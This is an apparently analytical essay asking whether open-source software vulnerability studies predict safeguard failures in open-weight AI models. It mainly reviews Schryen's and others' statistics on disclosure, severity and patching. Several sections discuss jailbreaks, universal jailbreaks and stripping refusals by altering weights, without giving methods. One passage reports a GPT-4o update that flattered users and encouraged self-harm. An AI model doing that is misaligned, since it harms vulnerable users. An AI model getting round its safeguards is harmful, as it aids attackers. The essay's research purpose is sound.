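# Do open-source software vulnerability statistics predict safeguard failures in open-weight AI models?

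## What is being compared, and what would count as a correct prediction?

Open-source software lets anyone read, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write. Users of closed-source software receive only a form that a machine can run. Programmers have argued for decades about which is safer. Supporters of openness expect many readers to find faults early, while skeptics doubt that anybody is reading and add that attackers can read the code too. Researchers who counted published faults and repairs mostly found that openness made less difference than the company or project behind the program. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared 17 widely used packages and traced the differences in repair to each vendor's policy.

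AI developers face what looks like much the same choice. Some publish a model for anyone to download, and others let outsiders use it only through servers that the company or a partner controls. Both groups usually add safeguards, meaning training or external filters intended to stop the model from giving harmful help, and people get around the safeguards in both cases. If the software findings also apply to AI models, we could use the long record of software faults to predict a good deal about these failures. Whether they do depends on how closely a failed safeguard resembles a software fault.

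### The life of a software vulnerability

A bug is any program behavior that the designers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to gain access to a system or cause harm. Schryen cites an estimate of roughly one bug for every 35 lines of code, so a large program contains many bugs, some of which will be vulnerabilities.

A programmer introduces a vulnerability through carelessness, through insecure tools or on purpose. The vendor misses it in testing and releases the program. Outsiders then look for faults, and the vendor may keep looking too. Somebody finds the vulnerability, either by accident or because a buyer pays for such discoveries.

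The finder now has to decide whether to publish. An attacker may prefer to share the discovery with few people, if any. A well-meaning finder has a harder choice, because publishing informs both defenders and attackers. A common compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Some discoveries never become public, so statistics on published vulnerabilities can't include them.

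The next step is the patch, a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. Vendors do not always write one. Schryen points out that leaving a vulnerability unpatched can make economic sense where customers bear most of the cost and competitors behave no better. A patch can also introduce a new vulnerability, and the process then starts again.

Schryen's diagram of the life cycle ends with the patch, but users still have to install it. Until they do, their machines are more exposed than before its release, because attackers can study the patch to find the vulnerability.

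Most of the statistics come from CVE, a public catalog with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability (CVE Program, *About CVE*). A partner organization assigns the vulnerability an identifier and adds a description and references, and the program then posts the record on its website. The record therefore shows when it was published, but not how long the fault had been in the code or who knew about it earlier.

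The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In the current version, a score of 7.0 or more is high and 9.0 or more is critical. Studies generally use the base score, which covers only the innate characteristics of the vulnerability, not whether anyone is exploiting it or how much the affected machine matters to its owner. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the database from which many researchers take these scores, and its *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." According to the same page, NIST's analysts assume the worst when a vendor announces a vulnerability but withholds details, and they enter a 10.0 if the vendor gives no details at all. This practice could bias comparisons of open and closed software, because it may make a secretive vendor's vulnerabilities look more severe than they are.

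The scores are also becoming less complete and less consistent. Submissions to the catalog rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced that from April 15, 2026 it would add severity scores and other details only to vulnerabilities that meet its priority criteria. It also stopped routinely adding its own score where the submitting organization had supplied one. Studies that repeat the older work on 2026 data will therefore rely on scores from many organizations.

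### Models, weights and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to someone else's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access between these two. For example, some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights.

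The common label "open source" is misleading for open-weight models here, because most of their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code, and some attach restrictive licenses. Even if developers published everything, the comparison with source code would be imperfect. A reviewer of source code can point to the line where a check is missing, but nobody can read billions of weights and find the one that makes a model give in to a particular request. Researchers do have tools for analyzing what happens inside a model. Bengio and colleagues cite a proof of concept in which such tools helped evaluators spot harmful behavior, but they do not rate the methods as competitive with other kinds of testing. So the classic argument for openness, that many readers will see the fault, does not apply to open weights. Open weights do give outsiders unlimited testing and the freedom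 to take the model apart.

Safeguards come in two layers. The first is trained refusal, which developers build into the weights by training the model on examples and feedback until it declines harmful requests. The second is external filters, separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. (Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, which limits what the model knows, not just what it is willing to say.) Only trained refusal is built into the downloaded weights. A developer can publish filters alongside them, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who hold the model can trivially switch the filters off.

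Safeguards fail in two ways. The first is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. A jailbreak does not change the model, so it is possible on both open-weight and closed models. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". The UK government's AI Security Institute found one for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

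"Safeguard failure" covers both jailbreaks and safeguard removal. Safeguard removal means altering the weights so that the model no longer refuses. Because this requires access to the weights, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a threat only to open-weight models, although Casper and colleagues observe that several experiments achieved something similar on closed models through the companies' own fine-tuning services. A company can monitor, restrict or shut down its fine-tuning service, but nobody can do the same for a copy of the model on a stranger's hard disk.

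### Where the two life cycles part

The table sets the steps side by side.

| Step | Software | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | A programmer writes a fault into a particular piece of code | No particular place: training leaves refusal incomplete | As for closed models. Safeguard removal has no counterpart to this step, because the possibility comes with the download |
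| Discovered | Someone reads the code or tests the program | Someone tries inputs | Someone tries inputs or alters a copy. Known removal methods may need no new discovery |
| Published | CVE record | Paper, developer's report or online post | The same, plus altered copies that people share |
| Patched | The vendor changes the code | The developer retrains the model, adds a filter or restores an earlier version | The developer can release a new version, but the old one stays as it was |
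| Installed | Each user or administrator installs the patch | No counterpart: everyone uses the host's copy | Optional, and those who want harmful help have no reason to do it |

A software fault is a single defect in one place, and a good patch removes it. AI developers can train a model against an attack only once they have examples of it, so each repair covers known attacks and perhaps some similar ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers keep finding new attacks.

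The more important difference is that the person who decides whether to install a software patch is usually someone an attack would hurt, while the person running an open-weight model may be the attacker. If a programmer deletes the password check from a private copy of an open-source program, that exposes one machine, and nobody would file a CVE for it. Deleting the refusals from a private copy of a capable model is nearly the same act, but it produces a tool that may help to harm other people. Software vulnerability statistics don't record that kind of failure.

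### Dates, counts and effort

Testing a prediction requires first deciding what to measure. There are three candidates, and they can lead to different conclusions.

Calendar time is the gap between a release and a published failure. Software researchers often use a related measure, the mean time between vulnerability disclosures, which is the number of days since a program's release divided by the number of vulnerabilities published in it. For a program released 1,000 days ago with 50 published vulnerabilities, the figure is 20 days. Schryen reports this figure for all 17 packages but warns against using it to rank their security, because a large and popular program attracts more people looking for vulnerabilities than a small and obscure one.

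Counts of reports have the same weakness. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by November 13, 2026, against another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI tools that search code for faults. Software can hardly have become twice as faulty in a year, so the increase reflects a change in searching. Raw counts are an even worse measure for AI models. Bengio and colleagues mention an initiative that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from a crowd of participants, and that number mainly reflects how many people were trying. Raw counts also ignore severity, since a universal jailbreak and a screenshot of a rude answer each count as one report.

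Effort is the work a competent attacker needs to do to find a failure. The UK AI Security Institute ran the same kind of test on two leading systems released six months apart, asking each for harmful help in biology. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to break one system, but more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak to break the other. If measured in days since release, the two results could look identical, since an expert can break either system on release day. Effort also varies with the request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, explains that a model can look robust in its developer's own report while people quickly post toxic output from it, because the company has focused on a subset of dangerous requests and left the others easier to break.

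Effort is the best of these measures for judging a safeguard, but it measures only the first discovery. Once somebody has published a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the next user may be able to use it with no effort until the developer blocks it.

### Four predictions and their tests

The software literature suggests that openness does not change how soon failures become public. The natural test is to count the days from release to the first published jailbreak for open-weight and closed models of similar popularity from the same period. Similar gaps would confirm the prediction, and it would be refuted if one kind were consistently jailbroken sooner. If nearly every model fails within a day or so, similar gaps will mean very little, and the comparison will have to use the effort needed to jailbreak each model instead. Safeguard removal should be timed separately, because a method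 that worked on last year's model may work on a new one the day it is released.

Openness should not change severity either. The severity of a safeguard failure is what the attacker gets out of it. This includes the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the capability gain, which is what the attacker can now do beyond what existing tools allowed. The prediction holds if failures in equally capable models are about equally severe on both measures, and it fails if failures in open-weight models are regularly more or less severe. The models compared must be equally capable because closed models have a lead, which the UK AI Security Institute, drawing on outside data, put at four to eight months. An equally complete failure therefore tends to give an attacker more from the best closed model than from the best open-weight one, even if both resist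 attack equally well.

The prediction about repair is that open products get fixes at least as fast as closed ones. The evidence for this is partly indirect. Schryen found that a median of 17.6% of published vulnerabilities were still unpatched in open-source packages, compared with 30.4% in closed ones, but did not measure how long the patches took. For models, the test needs to measure both the time until the developer releases a fix and the time until the faulty version is out of use. Open-weight developers could release fixes as quickly as closed developers while their faulty versions stay in use much longer. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm, which returned everyone to the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has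 more than 3 million downloads a month. The prediction is correct only if failures in open-weight models stop being usable about as soon as failures in closed ones do, so releasing a new version while the old one remains available would not be enough.

The boldest claim is that the developer's policy matters more than openness. The test is to compare how much safeguard strength varies among developers within each group, open-weight and closed, with the gap between the groups. The claim holds if careful and careless developers differ widely within each group and the groups overlap. It fails if open-weight models cluster at the weak end whatever their developers do. Because publishing the weights is itself a policy, the claim is meaningful only if "policy" means everything else: testing, training, filters and the response to reports.

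Early evidence is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into them, as one would expect from the software studies. But its testers broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones and about as fast as less well-defended closed ones, so the two groups overlapped only among the weaker systems. The strongest support for the prediction from software would be an open-weight model that resists both jailbreaks and safeguard removal about as long as the best-defended closed models do. If serious, well-funded attempts keep failing to produce one, then openness itself limits how strong safeguards can be.

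## Do open-source and closed-source programs differ in when vulnerabilities are published and how severe they are?

Most of the evidence comes from one data set. *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009) used it to compare when vulnerabilities were published and how severe they were, and the 2011 article added the vendors' patches. Neither open-source nor closed-source programs had consistently more frequent disclosures. Vulnerabilities in closed-source programs had higher severity scores, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The few other studies broadly agree. All of these studies rely on public records, which depend on who was searching for vulnerabilities as well as on the software's quality.

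### Seventeen packages

Schryen hand-picked 17 widely used programs of six types, eight open-source and nine closed-source, instead of drawing a large sample. Few people look for vulnerabilities in obscure programs, so the records for those programs are nearly empty. A fair comparison also needs programs that do the same job, and many open-source programs have no closed-source counterpart. Schryen excluded Windows Vista because Microsoft had released it only in January 2007.

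The vulnerabilities came from NIST's database as of January 31, 2009. Schryen checked by hand that each one affected the version being studied and dropped the few with contradictory records. The timing figures exclude vulnerabilities published before the version's release, since those came from earlier versions. "Highly severe" means a CVSS base score of 7 or more.

The table gives each package's mean time between vulnerability disclosures, in days, and the share of its vulnerabilities that were highly severe.

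| Type | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Firefox 2: 5.16 days, 36.5% | Internet Explorer 7: 13.29 days, 46.0% |
| Email client | Thunderbird 1: 13.79 days, 47.3% | Outlook Express 6: 120.73 days, 39.1% |
| Web server | Apache 2: 40.63 days, 18.8% | IIS 5: 40.90 days, 36.1% |
| Office suite | OpenOffice 2: 63.16 days, 63.2% | Microsoft Office 2003: 19.22 days, 67.7% |
| Operating system | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4: 5.48 days, 23.1%; Debian 3.1: 6.45 days, 23.2% | Windows 2000: 9.35 days, 57.9%; Windows XP: 8.97 days, 57.9%; Mac OS X 10.2: 4.64 days, 41.3% |
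| Database | MySQL 5: 46.00 days, 12.1%; PostgreSQL 8: 58.96 days, 36.0% | Oracle 10g: 29.75 days, 33.3%; DB2 v8: 136.38 days, 53.9% |

### Time between disclosures

Firefox 2 had a newly published vulnerability every 5.16 days on average, compared with every 13.29 days for Internet Explorer 7. Among email clients, Thunderbird had disclosures almost nine times as often as Outlook Express. The office suites show the opposite pattern, with a disclosure every 63.16 days for OpenOffice and every 19.22 days for Microsoft Office. The average intervals for the two web servers differ by about six hours. Both Linux products had less frequent disclosures than Mac OS X but more frequent ones than the two versions of Windows. The open-source databases fall between Oracle and DB2 in disclosure frequency.

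The abstract of the 2009 paper summarizes the pattern differently: open-source programs had shorter gaps between disclosures in half of the cases, and the other cases showed no differences. The office suites don't fit easily into that summary, since the closed-source one had disclosures three times as often. On either reading, the gaps varied more with the type of program than with whether it was open-source. Operating systems had a disclosure every 5 to 9 days, and databases had one every 30 to 136 days.

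Schryen also plotted the cumulative number of disclosures for each package. The total rose in roughly a straight line for 12 of the 17 packages, and the exceptions were two open-source and three closed-source packages. This pattern is consistent with *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, in which Rescorla, using earlier data, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for years. A constant rate would mean that finding and fixing vulnerabilities hardly reduces the number that remain.

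Programs with similar averages can differ greatly in their first months. Apache 2 and IIS 5 have almost the same mean gap between published vulnerabilities, yet nobody published one in Apache 2 for 367 days after its release, while the first ones in IIS 5 appeared quickly. Apache's programmers had rewritten much of the code, so knowing the old version was little help in searching the new one, but Schryen doubts that this explains a whole year. Three closed-source packages had similar delays of 202 days (Oracle), 316 days (Microsoft Office) and 460 days (DB2). Oracle's ended when ten vulnerabilities appeared in NIST's database on a single day, so somebody had probably known about them for some time.

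The early months matter most for the comparison with AI because it is based on the first published jailbreak. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied the corresponding period in open and closed software, from release to the fourth disclosed vulnerability. They concluded that factors outside the software, such as how well attackers already know the code, influence the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does.

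The dates are imprecise because a vulnerability may become public well before it reaches NIST's database, and Schryen knew of no source with reliable disclosure dates. The delay may also differ between open and closed software, because closed-source vendors have no public code repository where a fix could reveal a vulnerability early. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) describes how Firefox's developers put security fixes into a public repository before announcing the vulnerability, which lets an attentive outsider learn of it before its official publication. The paper lists Chromium, Apache, the Linux kernel and OpenSSL as projects that do the same.

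### Severity

Schryen took the median severity score of each package and then the median across each group. The result was 5.7 for open source and 6.8 for closed source. The median share of highly severe vulnerabilities was 30.28% for open packages and 45.95% for closed ones. (The individual shares in the table give 29.6% for the open packages, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

Schryen then applied the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all 17 packages together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It gave p = 0.11 for the median scores and p = 0.06 for the shares. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if openness made no difference. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if p is below 0.05, so Schryen found neither difference significant.

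Readers can repeat the second test from the table. Pairing each of the eight open packages with each of the nine closed ones gives 72 pairs, and the closed package has the higher share of severe vulnerabilities in 56 of them. If openness made no difference, we would expect about 36. The result missed statistical significance by one pair, and an ordinary t-test on the same shares would have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. It would be wrong to choose a test afterwards for its answer, but a result this close to the threshold is poor evidence that the groups are alike.

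The test also doesn't account for what each program is used for. In 12 of the 14 pairs of open and closed programs that do the same job, the closed program has the higher share. The exceptions are Thunderbird against Outlook Express and PostgreSQL against Oracle. The pairs overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 12 out of 14 independent pairs would be, but the difference looks more likely to be real when programs with the same purpose are compared.

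That would not necessarily mean that closed programs have worse faults. Part of the gap may arise because NIST scores vulnerabilities harshly when vendors withhold details. A vendor that announces serious faults and quietly fixes minor ones would also have a high share of severe vulnerabilities among those it publishes. The scores are also partly a matter of opinion. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) describes a vulnerability that scored 7.2 (high) in GitHub's database and 9.1 (critical) in the official CVE record. The scores differed only because one entry assumed the attacker needs local access and the other assumed an attack over a network.

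### What 8 packages against 9 can establish

A study comparing 8 packages with 9 can easily miss a real difference in severity, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no difference. The share of highly severe vulnerabilities varies among packages of the same kind with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If closed-source programs really had a share 14 points higher, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about half the time. Finding it four times out of five would take about 18 packages of each kind, or about 67 of each if the difference were 7 points.

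To show that two groups are equal, a researcher has to say in advance what difference would be too small to matter, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Schryen did not set such a limit, and 17 packages would have been too few for a strict one. By a standard calculation, the shares are consistent with a gap of anywhere from almost zero to about 30 percentage points.

The 17 packages provide less information than 17 independent ones would. Six of the nine closed packages come from Microsoft, so the closed group is close to a study of one company. The two versions of Windows even have the same share of severe vulnerabilities to two decimal places. Among the open packages, Firefox and Thunderbird both come from Mozilla, and Red Hat and Debian distribute much of the same software.

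The results on patches have the same limitation. The share of vulnerabilities left unpatched varied more among closed packages than among open ones, which matters more here than the lower median for open packages. Among open packages, the share ranged from 5% for Thunderbird to 26% for Apache, with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. Among closed packages, it ranged from 4% for Microsoft Office to 66% for Internet Explorer, with a standard deviation of 24.7 points.

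Schryen gives no significance test for the unpatched shares. The argument that the vendor matters more than openness rests on how widely these shares vary among closed-source products. Some had almost every vulnerability patched and others had most left unpatched, which being closed-source cannot explain. But Microsoft sold the products at both extremes, so a single company policy can't explain the variation either, unless it treated products very differently. Schryen suggests that Microsoft prioritized severe vulnerabilities. In all six Microsoft products, the unpatched vulnerabilities were milder than the patched ones (in Internet Explorer, the median scores were 5.0 and 9.3). Schryen also notes that no open-source package had an extremely high unpatched share, a possible advantage of openness that a comparison of medians would miss.

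The evidence that the vendor matters more than whether a program is open or closed source is strongest for patching. For publication timing and severity, the claim rests mostly on a lack of evidence that the two kinds of software differ, so predictions about AI models should not treat their equality as an established finding.

### Hundreds of vulnerabilities instead of 17 packages

When there are few packages to compare, one option is to compare individual vulnerabilities, as Altinkemer, Rees and Sridhar (2006) did for operating systems in *Vulnerabilities and Risk Management of Open Source Software*. They started with about 700 vulnerabilities from a period ending in May 2004 and had complete records for 454. Another 170 lacked only the date of discovery, which they estimated by random draws based on the complete records, so more than a quarter of the 624 dates are estimates.

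New vulnerabilities arrived every 4.64 days on average in open-source systems and every 4.82 days in proprietary ones. If we treat the arrivals as independent, samples of this size rule out a true difference of more than about two days either way. This appears to be much better evidence of similarity than a non-significant result from 17 packages.

The averages seem to pool all the open-source systems into one series of vulnerabilities and all the proprietary systems into another. Over a fixed period, the mean gap between vulnerabilities in a series is roughly the length of the period divided by the number of vulnerabilities. The study had 305 open-source vulnerabilities and 317 proprietary ones, so the mean gaps had to be similar. If the study had included one more Linux product with its own vulnerabilities, the open-source gap would have shrunk without any program becoming less secure.

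The severity comparison does not have this problem. High-severity vulnerabilities made up 48.5% of the open-source total (148 of 305) and 53.9% of the proprietary total (171 of 317). This difference is in the same direction as Schryen's but about a third as large, and it could easily be due to chance. However, the sample is too small to rule out a real gap of 10 points. Finding the same direction in two studies makes a modest difference in severity scores somewhat more believable, but both studies use scores from the same government database and could share its biases.

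Altinkemer and colleagues also tested a common defense of proprietary software, that it has more reported faults because it is a bigger target. Open-source systems had less than 3% of the market, by figures that cover personal computers but not servers, yet they had about as many published vulnerabilities. The researchers took this as evidence against the defense. The evidence would be stronger if attention from people who look for vulnerabilities followed market share, but they may prefer programs whose code they can read, or systems that run important servers, even if those have few desktop users. The version published in 2008, *Vulnerabilities and Patches of Open Source Software*, keeps the main conclusion that the two kinds of system have similar vulnerabilities and that open-source providers are marginally quicker to patch, and calls for much more research.

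### How long faults stay hidden

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied how long vulnerabilities stay in OpenBSD before anyone reports them. OpenBSD is an open-source operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched old versions of the code to find out when each had entered. Eighty-seven (62%) were already present in version 2.3, the first version in the study.

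Half of those old faults went undiscovered for at least 2.6 years (961 days) after the release of version 2.3. The figure is a minimum because that version probably contained other faults that nobody had found by 2005. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two thirds of the version's faults by then.

Schryen remarks that this result seems to refute the claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." It counts against the strong version of that claim, that faults in open code are found quickly, since OpenBSD had unusually careful reviewers. It does not show that faults last longer in open software than in closed software, because the study included no closed system. Ozment and Schechter could date the faults only because every change to OpenBSD's code is on public record. Outsiders cannot do the same for closed software such as Windows,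 so the comparison that would settle the question requires data that only closed-source vendors have.

In the study, reports of old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, whereas Rescorla found no clear decline in three of four other operating systems. Searching for vulnerabilities can apparently reduce the number left to find, but slowly.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. The median lifetime of a vulnerability was 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 days in Firefox. These are low estimates because they assume that each vulnerability was introduced at the latest date the changed code allows. At the same age, Firefox had nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code as OpenBSD. Openness cannot explain this difference,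 since both projects are open. The result loosely supports the idea that the project matters more than openness, but a browser and an operating system do different jobs, and Firefox has far more users.

### Comparisons since 2011

Few researchers have compared open and closed programs directly since Schryen's article, and nobody seems to have repeated its design on software from 2025 or 2026. A later comparison by Synopsys, which sells code-scanning tools, counted defects instead. For a report on 2014, the company examined more than 10 billion lines of code and found 0.61 defects per 1,000 lines in open-source code and 0.76 in commercial code, according to SecurityWeek. But a defect is not necessarily a vulnerability, and the commercial code complied better with security standards. Recent academic work tends to study open source alone. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), for example, follows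 reported vulnerabilities in open-source packages over many years without a closed-source group.

Repeating the comparison would also be harder now. According to BetaNews' *CVE system struggling to keep pace with modern development*, the software company Sonatype found that 64% of 1,552 open-source vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 had no severity score from NIST's database. If NIST prioritizes serious vulnerabilities, leaving out the unscored ones could bias a repeat of Schryen's severity test.

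The two groups also overlap more than they did in 2009, when it was still reasonable to treat Internet Explorer and Firefox as examples of two separate ways of making software. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* reports that the security company Black Duck found open-source components in nearly every commercial application it audited. The mean number of vulnerabilities per application rose from 280 to 581 in one year. When a closed product contains a faulty open-source component, the fault belongs to both groups, so anyone comparing them has to decide where to count it.

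### Popularity, size and attention

Even a much larger study would have to account for differences in the programs' popularity and size. Schryen wanted to correct for both but found reliable figures for only a few packages.

Even where the figures exist, a correction can create new problems. Shi and colleagues wanted to compare OpenBSD and Firefox fairly, but the first version they studied came out in 1998 for OpenBSD and in 2011 for Firefox. Comparing them over the same calendar years means comparing a mature program with a young one. Comparing each program's first nine years avoids that, but the people looking for vulnerabilities in OpenBSD in its early years had older tools than those who later examined Firefox. Shi and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

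Attention is the hardest factor to measure. As Ozment and Schechter point out, a vulnerability report does not include how many people examined the program, how long they spent or how skilled they were. New code with security functions may attract extra searchers because it is important, and then appear to be the worst code in the system. Steven Christey of MITRE, which maintained the CVE list, advised against using a product's long history of bugs to compare its security with that of other products in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* (2006). Christey thought it was better to ask how thoroughly people had audited the product, who they were, and how complex the remaining vulnerabilities were. A program whose recent faults are all obscure may have a long record because experts have already removed the easy ones.

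AI tools are now changing which software gets searched for vulnerabilities. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, published in 2026 by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes an AI system that finds and validates vulnerabilities in open-source software with little human help. If many groups do the same, vulnerability counts will rise faster for open programs than for closed ones, even if the programs' quality stays the same.

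### Vulnerabilities that nobody publishes

Vendors can also fix a vulnerability without disclosing it. *AI Code Sandboxes* lists three possible reasons for a low CVE count: the program has no bugs, nobody has looked for them, or the developers fixed them silently. The first is unlikely for any substantial program, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish between the other two.

Open-source projects, like closed-source vendors, sometimes fix vulnerabilities without reporting them. OpenBSD's developers fixed many this way during a long security audit before version 2.2, which is partly why Ozment and Schechter started their study at version 2.3. Shi and colleagues found 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities by reading the project's own notices, and 136 of them had no CVE identifier, so a study that relied on CVE records would have missed about half. Counting identifiers can also undercount vulnerabilities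 because one identifier may cover several, as 175 of the Firefox identifiers did.

Outsiders can use an open project's public code and notices to find many of the vulnerabilities missing from its counts, but a closed vendor's silent fixes are much harder to detect. This and researchers' preference for code they can read should both make closed software look better on counts than it is. The popularity of products such as Windows has the opposite effect. Similar counts could therefore hide a real advantage for either open or closed programs, and none of these studies measured the biases well enough to say which.

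## Does publishing a software vulnerability speed up its repair or its exploitation?

Publishing a vulnerability leads vendors to patch it sooner and attackers to exploit it sooner. Users benefit only if they install the patch before somebody attacks them, and few studies measured whether they did. Being open source seems to matter more here than it did for disclosure dates. Open-source vendors patch faster, but one large study found that attackers were also quicker to exploit open-source vulnerabilities.

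### Pressure on the vendor

A vendor that hears privately about a vulnerability can put off the repair, because few customers will know about it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, measured how publication affects the speed of repair. They combined records from CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports to vendors, with records from SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. Publication raised the probability that a vendor would release a patch at any given moment, if it had not already done so, nearly two and a half times.

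Statisticians call this probability a hazard rate. It is the chance that something happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose there are 100 secret, unpatched vulnerabilities and vendors patch two of them on the first day. The hazard rate is 2% a day. If it stays at 2%, vendors will have patched about 45 of the 100 after 30 days, and it will take them about 34 days to patch half. Now suppose that someone publishes all 100 on the first day and the hazard rate rises to 5%. Vendors will then have patched about 79 after 30 days, and they will reach the halfway point in about 14. (Only the ratio of 2.5 comes from the study. The other numbers are invented.)

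The hazard ratio multiplies the chance of a patch that existed before publication. If publication raises a slow vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 0.1% to 0.25%, 93% of its published vulnerabilities will still have no patch after a month. If the vendor has gone out of business, the chance is zero with or without publication.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues also found that open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones. This fits Schryen's finding that the median share of unpatched vulnerabilities was lower in open-source packages. Both kinds of vendors patched severe vulnerabilities sooner than less severe ones.

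Vulnerabilities aren't published at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Finders may publish because the vendor is ignoring the problem, which would make publication look less effective than it is. They may also publish when they know a patch is nearly ready, which would make it look more effective.

### Most patches come before publication

Publishing a vulnerability can make a vendor fix it sooner only if it is still unpatched when it becomes public. Li and Paxson (2017) found in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* that most vulnerabilities in open-source projects are already patched by then. They searched NIST's vulnerability database for entries that linked to a fix in Git, the system most open-source programmers use to record changes to their code, and collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects.

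They also improved on the database's dates, which Schryen had found unreliable, by searching advisories, mailing lists and bug reports for earlier mentions. This moved the estimated disclosure date earlier by a median of 27 days.

Developers had written a fix by the day of disclosure for 78.8% of the open-source vulnerabilities. The other 21.2% were public and unpatched, and about a quarter of those were still unpatched 30 days later. Li and Paxson cite an earlier finding that about 30% of Windows vulnerabilities were unpatched at disclosure. The lower open-source figure may not show an advantage for open source, because the two studies used different methods and periods. The open-source sample also included only vulnerabilities that were eventually fixed.

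Developers tended to patch severe vulnerabilities first. They had patched 88.1% of high-severity vulnerabilities before public disclosure, compared with 78.2% of medium-severity and 58.8% of low-severity ones. Among those still unpatched at disclosure, they also patched the severe ones sooner, as in the CERT data.

But severity had almost no relation to how long a vulnerability had been in the code before its repair. Li and Paxson estimated each vulnerability's minimum age from the date the repaired lines had last changed. In the median project, the typical vulnerability was at least 438 days old, and a third of all the vulnerabilities were more than three years old. One in Kerberos 5, which checks users' identities, was over 21 years old. Developers apparently hurry to repair severe vulnerabilities but don't find them any sooner. Faster patching therefore shortens a vulnerability's life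 only slightly, although it may remove the most dangerous period, since more people know about the vulnerability by then.

Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% of the security fixes in their data set were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors. They extrapolated from 50 vulnerabilities, checked by hand, that had needed several changes over more than a day. The first patch was incomplete in 26 of these cases and introduced a new error in 17. The true rates are probably higher, because the search found only repeat repairs that programmers had labeled as such. An incomplete patch typically took another six months to fix.

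Still, the median security fix changed only seven lines of code, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, and 70% of security fixes changed only one file. A maintainer who understands the program can often write such a patch quickly.

### Open projects reveal vulnerabilities early

Many open-source projects, like Firefox, publish a fix before they announce the vulnerability, which gives attentive attackers a head start. More than half of the vulnerabilities in Li and Paxson's data had a fix in the public code over a week before disclosure.

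More recent data show the same gap. *An empirical study on vulnerability disclosure management of open source software systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) followed 21,501 vulnerabilities in 8,073 GitHub projects from 2017 to 2023. When developers wrote the fix before the official disclosure, the median time between the two was 38 days. In about a third of those cases, they added the fix directly to the project's code with a note that mentioned security, so an attacker could have found it with a keyword search.

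People who find vulnerabilities also sometimes reveal them early. For 42% of the vulnerabilities, somebody had opened a public report on GitHub before the official disclosure, typically 39 days earlier. Liu and colleagues surveyed 770 contributors to such projects, and 81% preferred coordinated disclosure. But 60% of the projects had neither a security policy nor a private contact address, so a well-meaning finder had no obvious way to report privately.

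Projects differ greatly in when their vulnerabilities become public. GPAC, a multimedia project, asks people to report vulnerabilities in its public tracker, and 99% of its vulnerabilities were publicly reported before disclosure. The Spring framework, which programmers use to build business software, takes reports by email and releases the fix on the day of disclosure. Both are open-source, so again the project's policy explains the difference better than openness does.

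Liu and colleagues report that developers had fixed 78% of the vulnerabilities before disclosure, almost the same share as Li and Paxson found. The match is partly a coincidence, because Liu and colleagues dated disclosure from the official record instead of the first public mention. Their breakdown of the order of events shows that developers fixed only about 60% of the vulnerabilities before any public report or official record. Developers fixed about 21% after a public report, and another 17% had a public report but no fix when the study ended.

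Of the vulnerabilities first reported publicly, 44% were never fixed. This is probably consistent with the finding that publication speeds up repair, because there was often no one to pressure. The researchers examined 100 of the unfixed vulnerabilities by hand and found that most belonged to projects whose maintainers had stopped work before the official disclosure, so their hazard rate, in the terms of the earlier example, was zero.

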